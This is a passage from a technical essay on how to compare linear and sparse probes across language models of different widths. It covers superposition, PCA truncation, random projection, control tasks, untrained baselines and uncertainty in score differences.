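Researchers must still judge whether the other phrases that activate a neuron are unrelated. A neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons may have a single meaning, and Gurnee and colleagues note that there is no formal test for this. Their own labels changed on closer inspection. Neurons that seemed to detect athletes in a particular sport turned out to respond to the sport in general, except for the hockey neuron, which seemed to respond to Canada.

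### A rotated basis and the number of features

A rotation can also produce low accuracy with one neuron and high accuracy with several, even without superposition, when there are only as many features as neurons. If the two features rotated by 45° are each present half the time, independently of each other, the best probe on a single neuron has an F1 of 0.8, while a probe on both neurons is perfect.

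Gurnee and colleagues reply that the neuron basis is meaningful and that features outnumber neurons. They argue that if a model had enough neurons, training would tend to give each feature its own, because features that share a neuron interfere with each other. The random-direction test supports the first claim. For the second, they point to the enormous number of phrases and facts that a model can recognise. GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons and probably stores information about more people than that. Most names consist of several tokens, so the model needs some nonlinear step to recognise them.

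The argument is plausible, but it does not rest on a count of features. If a model represented more separate features than it has neurons, at least one layer would have to represent more features than that layer has neurons. But it is unclear how many separate features a model needs for its knowledge of people. It might recognise many people through combinations of features for first names, surnames, countries and professions. The experiment covered 21 compound words in layers of 8,192 neurons, so the claim that features outnumber neurons comes from general reasoning about language.

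Later work also weakens the assumption that neurons would specialise if there were enough of them. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Lecomte and colleagues of networks with enough dimensions to give each feature its own. Random initial weights sometimes assigned several features to the same neuron, and noise or a penalty favouring sparse activations then kept them there. A neuron can therefore become polysemantic by chance, even in a privileged basis with enough neurons for every feature.

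### Sparser features in larger models

Fewer neurons per probed feature would not mean less superposition in the layer, even if needing several neurons were a reliable sign of superposition. If each of the 157 features in the size sweep had a dedicated neuron, they would occupy less than 8% of a layer in the smallest Pythia model and less than 1% in the largest. The probes provide little information about how the remaining neurons are used.

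The probed features are also unusual because people chose ones that are easy to name and label, and many are very common in text. In the toy models that Anthropic researchers published in 2022, the most important features each had their own dimension, while less important ones shared dimensions. If large language models represent features the same way, probes for verbs and programming languages test the features least likely to be in superposition.

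Suppose a layer of 2,048 neurons represents 10,000 features and a layer of 16,384 represents 200,000. The number of features per neuron rises from about 5 to about 12. The wider layer could still have a dedicated neuron for each of the 157 probed features while the narrower one spreads some of them over several neurons. A sparse probe would then measure greater sparsity in the wider layer, even though that layer has more superposition. Probing much rarer features, such as word pairs far below the thousand most common, would be a better test.

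A probe on one input can even score almost perfectly when two features share that input. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a single activation value stores two independent features as $h = f_1 - f_2$, where each feature is 1 with a small probability $p$ and otherwise 0. A linear regression recovers only half of either feature's variance, however small $p$ is. A decoder that applies a ReLU recovers all but a fraction $p/(1-p)$ of the variance, so it recovers about 99% when $p$ is 1%.

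A classifier avoids the limitation of linear regression here because its threshold is nonlinear. A probe that predicts the first feature whenever $h$ is above 0.5 fails only when both features are present. At $p = 1\%$ its F1 is 0.995, and a probe for the second feature does equally well with the opposite sign, so two features that share one dimension look like two perfectly sparse features. This exact scheme wouldn't work in a Pythia neuron, because its output is rarely far below zero, but the neuron shared by Python code and romance novels has the same effect if the probing dataset contains no romance novels.

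### How the number of features could grow with width

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied how superposition changes with width in a toy model similar to Anthropic's. The network compresses many sparse features into $m$ dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them with a ReLU. Some features are much more common than others. The researchers could produce either of two regimes by changing how strongly training shrinks or enlarges the weights.

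With weak superposition, the network represents roughly the $m$ most common features and ignores the rest, so its loss depends on how often the ignored features occur. With strong superposition, it represents all the features and its loss comes from interference between them. It then represents about $m^2/2$ features strongly, meaning with a vector longer than 1, provided the data contain that many. The average squared overlap between those vectors falls roughly as $1/m$.

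Applying these formulas to the residual-stream widths of the smallest and largest Pythia models gives

| Width | Strongly represented features | Features per dimension | Average squared overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | about 131,000 | 256 | 0.0020 |
| 4,096 | about 8.4 million | 2,048 | 0.00024 |

The wider layer has eight times as many features per dimension, but any two of them interfere only an eighth as much. So its features could be easier to read even though it has more superposition. This is true of the toy model, and the table is not an estimate for Pythia.

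The two regimes also suggest different explanations for a neuron that appears only in larger models. In the weak regime, the smaller model hasn't learned the feature. Liu and colleagues place the quantization model of scaling, which Gurnee and colleagues used to explain their results, in this regime. In the strong regime, the smaller model already represents the feature, but with more interference. A one-neuron probe could improve with size in either case. A nonlinear probe on the smaller model's whole layer would be more informative, because it might recover the feature in the strong regime.

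Liu and colleagues compared their theory with four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that converts the model's final activations into predictions. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as $1/m$. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as $m^{-0.91}$, close to the predicted exponent of $-1$. They concluded that language models are in the strong regime.

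These measurements don't show how the number of features grows with width, because the researchers fixed that number when they chose tokens as the features. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of tokens per dimension falls from about 98 at width 512 to 12 at width 4,096. The decline in overlap is also weak evidence about what training does, since random directions have an average squared overlap of $1/m$ too. The matrix they examined is applied to the residual stream, so the results don't directly apply to MLP neurons.

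Shi and colleagues review a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit on how many features a network can compute, as opposed to store. For certain families of yes-or-no functions, the number that a network of fixed depth and width $m$ can compute grows no faster than $m^2/\log m$. This upper limit allows the number of computed features to grow faster than width, but it doesn't show how close trained models come to it.

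### Linear probes under strong superposition

Superposition also affects how much a linear probe can recover, depending on the layer's width. Suppose a layer represents a million features, of which 100 are active at a time. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, estimate that a nonlinear method could recover all the active features from about 920 dimensions, while a linear one would need about 20,000. By these estimates, a typical layer with 4,096 dimensions would be wide enough for the nonlinear method but not for the linear one.

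If the number of features stayed the same, widening the layer would bring it closer to the point where linear probes can read all of them. Probe scores could therefore rise with model size because of the extra width, even if the models learned the same features. The figure of 20,000 is only a rough guide because it ignores constant factors. Shi and colleagues also state the underlying theorem only for cases where the number of active features is at most on the order of the logarithm of the total, which is about 14 for a million features. The theorem concerns recovering every feature at once, so a probe for one common property may need far less width.

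In a simulation, Barin-Pacela and colleagues showed that a linear model can predict one property well enough to classify it even when it recovers the full set of variables poorly. They generated up to 10,000 hidden variables, with at most ten active in each example, and mixed them linearly into a smaller number of activation values. They trained a linear regression to predict the true values of all the variables from these activations. With 10,000 variables, the average correlation between the true and predicted values was only 0.07. But when they used the prediction for one variable to classify whether that variable was above 0.5, the AUROC was about 0.93, even on combinations of variables left out of training. Probing only that variable would not have shown how hard the others were to recover.

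The activations contained the information, since a sparse-coding algorithm given the true mixing directions recovered the variables with an average correlation of at least 0.95. For each example separately, the algorithm chooses a small set of active variables that reproduces the activations.

Superposition may not be the only reason the linear regression did so badly. With 5,000 training examples and ten active variables in each, the average variable was active in only about five examples. The regression therefore had very little data for learning most of the directions, whereas the sparse-coding algorithm received them in advance. The variable used for the AUROC test may have been active much more often, because the sampling procedure handled it separately. Training the regression on far more examples would show how much of the failure is due to superposition.

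## Choosing the shared dimension and reading disagreements

A probe's score depends on both what the layer represents and how the researcher limits the probe's inputs, so a single matched score isn't enough to tell which of two models represents a property better. PCA truncation, random projection and sparse probes remove different information, so a researcher can learn something by running all three on the same examples and looking at where the results disagree.

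### A protocol for widths 512 and 4,096

Take Pythia 70M and Pythia 6.9B, with residual streams of 512 and 4,096 values. A comparison could go like this:

1. Give both models the same labelled texts and the same training, validation and test splits.
2. Train a ridge-penalised probe on each model's full layer. Choose the layer and the penalty on validation data, with equally many candidates for both models.
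3. Train probes on 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 principal components, and on random projections to the same sizes. Draw at least 20 random matrices for each model and size.
4. Train sparse probes with $k$ from 1 to 256, selecting the neurons on training data only.
5. At every setting, subtract the narrow model's score from the wide model's and estimate the uncertainty of that difference.
6. Repeat all of this with several numbers of labels.

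Related examples should stay on the same side of the train-test split. Yu and colleagues had stories in both Chinese and English, so they trained separate probes for each language, which kept translations of training stories out of the test set. For stories built from templates, they tested each probe on a type of scenario missing from its training data.

The task also has to be hard enough for a difference to show. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 language models with between 32 and one million labels. They built their own datasets because many public ones were too easy. On 7 of 14 public safety datasets, a probe on Qwen2.5 7B reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 with just 32 labels. For most models, their simpler probe chose from five relative depths, between 40% of the way through the model and the last layer, so it had the same number of layers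 to choose from in deep and shallow models.

A sweep is necessary because the best $m$ depends on the data. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, derived the best $m$ for regression on idealised Gaussian data and found that it changes with the number of labels, the noise in them, and how closely the task aligns with the leading components. They also probed Pythia models for the sentiment of film reviews. With about 2,000 labels, some truncation helped the models that had trained longest. With more labels, accuracy rose steadily with $m$, and with about 100 labels the best $m$ was large again. On nine datasets, they found no systematic difference between the 70M and 410M models. This gives mild support for using the same $m$ in both, though those models are only 512 and 1,024 wide.

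Their theory also shows why $m$ should not be close to the number of training examples $n$ when the probe has no penalty. In ordinary linear regression, the error due to noisy labels is proportional to

$$\frac{\min(m/n,\,1)}{\lvert m/n - 1\rvert}$$

With 2,000 labels, this is 0.34 for 512 inputs, 42 for 2,048 and 0.95 for 4,096. A model of width 2,048 could look much worse than one of width 4,096 just because its width is close to the number of labels. A well-tuned ridge penalty largely removes this peak.

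At $m = 512$, PCA keeps all the information in the narrow layer, and a random square matrix almost always does too. Both probes should match the narrow model's full-width score, apart from small effects of the penalty, so a large discrepancy suggests a mistake. The wide model can still lose information at this size, so comparing the two models at 512 inputs each can put the wide one at a disadvantage.

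Sparse probes use MLP neuron activations, so the researcher should compare their scores with those of full-width, PCA and random-projection probes on the same activations. Otherwise the scores could differ because one probe used the residual stream and another used the MLP.

### Uncertainty about the difference

Both models' probes tend to fail on the same hard examples, so separate error bars can exaggerate the uncertainty about the gap between them. Suppose the narrow model's probe is right on 85% of 2,000 test examples and the wide model's on 87%. Their 95% intervals, 83.4 to 86.6 and 85.5 to 88.5, overlap. But suppose that only the wide model's probe is right on 4% of the examples and only the narrow model's on 2%. The standard error of the difference is then

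$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04 + 0.02 - 0.02^2}{2000}} \approx 0.0055$$

and the interval for the lead runs from 0.9 to 3.1 points, which excludes zero.

For AUROC or F1, the researcher can resample the test examples many times and compute the gap between the models on each resample. The researcher can also redraw the training examples and the random matrices to include the variation they introduce.

Whether matching reduced the lead is a separate question. A lead can be significant at full width and not at $m = 64$ even if it barely changed. The researcher needs an interval for the change itself:

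$$\left(S_{\text{wide}} - S_{\text{narrow}}\right)_{\text{full}} - \left(S_{\text{wide}} - S_{\text{narrow}}\right)_{m}$$

It also helps to vary the analysis choices. Hoy and colleagues' study of sky surveys repeated the full-width analysis with ridge penalties from 0.01 to 100, and the size trend stayed between 0.0072 and 0.0085. The study also refitted its translations 200 times after shuffling which objects belonged together, and the real trend was larger than all 200 shuffled ones.

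More test examples make a comparison of two models more precise, but the gap between those two may still differ a lot from the general effect of size. Wu and Wei fitted a power law to probe error in seven sizes of Qwen2.5 and got an exponent of 0.22, which means error falls by about 14% each time the model doubles in size. When they used only two neighbouring sizes, the exponent ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, so in one pair the larger model did worse. With four neighbouring sizes, the range narrowed to between 0.17 and 0.25.

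### Other quantities to match

Matching the number of inputs is only one option. If the narrow model's probe gets 64 principal components, the wide model's probe could get any of the following:

| Matched quantity | Inputs from the wide model | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 64 | How well do 64 components predict the label? |
| Share of variance | about 274 | How well do the components holding 70% of the variance predict it? |
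| Fraction of the width | 512 | How well does the leading eighth of the components predict it? |

The figure of 274 holds if the variance of the $i$-th component is proportional to $1/i$, as in an earlier example. Matching the share of variance makes the summaries of the two layers equally complete, but here it gives one probe over four times as many inputs as the other.

Matching the fraction $m/d$ corrects for the greater loss that random projection can cause in wider layers. In the example with equal noise in every direction, projecting 512 values to 64 and 4,096 values to 512 both give 76.0% accuracy. But the wide model's probe still has eight times as many inputs, the difference that matching dimensions was supposed to remove.

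For a linear probe on a yes-or-no label, matching the number of parameters is the same as matching the number of inputs. Other types of probe can have equal parameter counts and still differ greatly. A quadratic probe on 30 components has 496 parameters, almost as many as a linear probe on 512, but it can fit curved boundaries and uses far fewer directions.

A researcher can also match how flexibly the probes fit the data while letting both read their full layers. In ridge regression, the effective number of fitted coefficients is

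$$\text{df}(\lambda) = \sum_i \frac{s_i^2}{s_i^2 + \lambda}$$

where $s_i^2$ is again the sum of the squared training coordinates along component $i$. The researcher chooses $\lambda$ separately for each model so that this number is, say, 64 in both. Suppose the activations vary equally in every direction. Ridge then multiplies every coefficient by 1/8 in the narrow model and by 1/64 in the wide one. This lowers $R^2$ more in the wide model but leaves the order of each probe's predictions unchanged, so it has no effect on AUROC. Equal flexibility in this sense need not make a comparison of classifiers any fairer.

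Tuning the penalty separately for the best validation score measures how well a linear probe can do on each model, which is a more practical question. *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (2026) compares tuning with truncation on image models, using probes trained on partly corrupted labels. Truncation improved a probe with default settings, and random projections gave about 40% to 75% of that gain, so part of it came from having fewer inputs. But a full-width probe with a tuned penalty beat the tuned PCA probe in all six comparisons, by 0.6 to 2.7 points. Njaradi and colleagues instead found that PCA with a tuned $m$ matched or beat the full layer. How well each study tuned its full-width probe may explain the difference.

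### Limiting capacity without limiting inputs

A probe can score well on part-of-speech tagging by memorising the usual tag of each word. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task, and measured it on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

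| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The rank limit made memorising harder and hardly affected the real task. It works by splitting the probe's weight matrix, which has one row for each of the 45 tags, into two factors:

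$$A = LR, \qquad L \in \mathbb{R}^{45\times 10}, \quad R \in \mathbb{R}^{10\times d}$$

$R$ combines all $d$ of the layer's activation values into ten sums, and $L$ scores the tags from those sums. Training fits the sums using the labels, whereas PCA truncation to ten components computes its ten numbers without them.

A rank limit therefore doesn't match probes of different width. With 45 tags, a rank-10 probe has 5,570 weights at width 512 and 41,410 at width 4,096. The limit has no effect for a yes-or-no label, because a single row of weights already has rank 1.

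Running the same control task on both models can show whether the wider one makes memorising easier, but any difference may have little to do with the number of inputs. ELMo's first and second layers are equally wide, but Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes learned the random tags with 71.2% accuracy on the first and 65.2% on the second. They suggest that the first layer makes each word easier to identify. A wider model could have lower selectivity for the same reason.

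Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that researchers who want to know how much information a layer contains should use the most accurate probe available instead of limiting the probe. The same year, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the probe predicts each new batch of labels after training on the earlier batches. A probe that needs many examples predicts the early batches poorly, and those labels take more bits to transmit, so the total depends on how quickly the probe learns as well as how accurate it becomes.

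In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 probes fitted their training data almost perfectly, but 426 of them failed on new examples. The paper presents this as the problem that control tasks were designed to detect, although the held-out scores alone would have been enough to detect it. A control task is more useful when the probe can memorise something that recurs in the test set, such as words.

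*Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles labels between whole sequences instead of assigning them to words. On one task, the control probes stayed within 0.2 points of 50%, while the real probes scored almost 100%. Nothing a probe learns from the shuffled labels carries over to new sequences, so this control can reveal shortcuts such as a token's position but doesn't measure the capacity to memorise. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) applies controls with random labels and random embeddings to models of several sizes, including four Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

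### Untrained networks of the same width

Probing an untrained network with the same architecture shows how much of a score depends on training. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained recurrent network, and a linear probe still tagged 96.3% of words correctly, compared with 96.6% and 97.2% for the two trained layers. That result covers only one width. In Kutluozen and colleagues' simulation, the probe's score on an untrained network rose as the network widened, so each model being compared needs its own untrained baseline.

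Subtracting those baselines can mislead when scores are close to their maximum. Suppose training raises the wide model's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.98 and the narrow model's from 0.80 to 0.95. The narrow model gains more (0.15 versus 0.08), but training removes 80% of the wide model's error (1 − AUROC) and only 75% of the narrow model's. Reporting both the scores and the errors is safer.

A smaller trained model offers a different kind of baseline. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses one to study an unusual kind of response from a 70-billion-parameter model. Probes on that model reached a balanced accuracy of almost 0.87, while an identically configured probe on a 1-billion-parameter model that never gave such responses reached 0.72. The paper treats 0.72 as the accuracy achievable from the prompts alone, but acknowledges that the larger model may also extract more detail from the prompts.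 The larger model's extra width could also account for some of the gap. Dimension-matched probe inputs and an untrained network of the larger width would help to check this.

### Learning curves across model sizes

Wu and Wei measured learning curves across model sizes. They describe a probe's error, defined as one minus its AUROC, after training on $D$ labels as

$$E(D) = E_\infty + (0.5 - E_\infty)\,\frac{D_0}{D + D_0}$$

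where $E_\infty$ is the error that the probe approaches with unlimited labels and $D_0$ is the number of labels that takes it halfway there from chance. In one task, the probes had to distinguish true from false statements using all of a model's layers. $D_0$ fell from 8,200 labels for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, to 240 for the largest, with 72 billion. With a million labels, the error was still 0.18 for the smallest model and 0.056 for the largest.

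The probe on the largest model needed far fewer labels than the probe on the smallest model, even though it has about 30 times as many weights. It would have needed more labels if fitting those weights were the main difficulty. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports a similar but less regular trend, which was strongest with one to ten positive examples.

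Wu and Wei also trained a simpler linear probe that reads a single layer at the last token. With a million labels, its error fell by about 18% for each doubling of Qwen2.5's size. Even the probe on the largest model had about 120 labels per weight, so a shortage of labels can't explain the trend. The larger models' extra width could still explain it, because it gives a linear probe more functions of the input to combine.

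Repeating the curves at a fixed $m$ would help here, because both probes would then have the same number of labels per input.

### Patterns of disagreement

Suppose the sweep shows one of the following patterns. Except in the fourth row, the wide model leads at full width.

| Result | Explanations that remain | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The lead survives all three methods | Better learned representation; easier linear readout from width alone; differences in depth or training | Probe untrained networks, then models that differ only in width |
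| It survives PCA but not random projection | Random projection weakened a high-variance signal more in the wider layer | Reduce both layers to 512 components, then project both at random |
| It survives random projection but not PCA | The signal has low variance in the wide model; extreme coordinates fill the first components | Probe the discarded components; standardise and repeat |
| The wide model leads only at $k = 1$ | A more dedicated neuron; more neurons to choose from; a label that fits one model's neurons better | Sample equally many neurons from both layers; test the chosen neurons on varied text |
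| The lead disappears as labels increase | The wide model's representation takes fewer labels to learn; both probes have reached the task's ceiling | Repeat at fixed $m$; use a harder task |

If one model keeps its lead in every matched comparison, the number of probe inputs is an unlikely explanation, but the models may still differ in many other ways. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) trains language models at six widths from 512 to 3,072 with the same depth, text and training procedure, and uses eight random seeds. Probing models like these would come much closer to isolating the effect of width, though the paper itself isn't a probing study.

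If the lead survives only PCA, reducing both layers to 512 principal components before the random projection gives it inputs of equal width. In the example with equal noise, this would raise the wide model's accuracy at $m = 64$ from 59.9% to 76.0%, the same as the narrow model's. If the lead then returns, the larger loss in the wider layer probably hid it.

If a lead survives only random projection, the researcher can train a probe on the components that PCA discarded. A high held-out score would show that truncation removed useful information. The wide model has 4,032 discarded components when $m = 64$, so the researcher should either tune the penalty carefully or randomly project these components to 64 inputs.

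If the wider model leads only at $k = 1$, the models differ in how the signal is arranged across neurons, since probes with more neurons do equally well on both. Repeatedly sampling as many neurons from the wide layer as the narrow one has can help distinguish two of the possible explanations. If the lead comes from one dedicated neuron, draws that include it will score as high as before, while the rest will score much lower. If it comes from having more neurons to choose from, nearly all draws will score slightly lower.

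The wide model's lead can be real even if it fades with more labels. The same information may be easier to learn from the wide model, which matters to anyone with few labels. But if both probes have reached an AUROC of 0.99, the lead may have faded because scores that close to the maximum can't differ much.

Matching can also remove the wide model's lead altogether. The lead may still have been real, because all three methods can discard the information that produced it. One check is to add 3,584 columns of random noise to the narrow model's activations and retrain its probe with a tuned penalty. If the probe's held-out score doesn't rise, extra inputs alone are unlikely to have produced the lead.

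A stricter check passes the narrow layer's 512 values through a fixed random nonlinear layer with 4,096 outputs. This adds no information, but it lets a linear probe use some nonlinear patterns in the original values. If this closes the gap between the narrow and wide models, the wide model may have been ahead only because its information was easier to read linearly. If the gap remains, the wide model may contain information that the narrow one lacks, although a single random layer can't make every nonlinear pattern readable to a linear probe.
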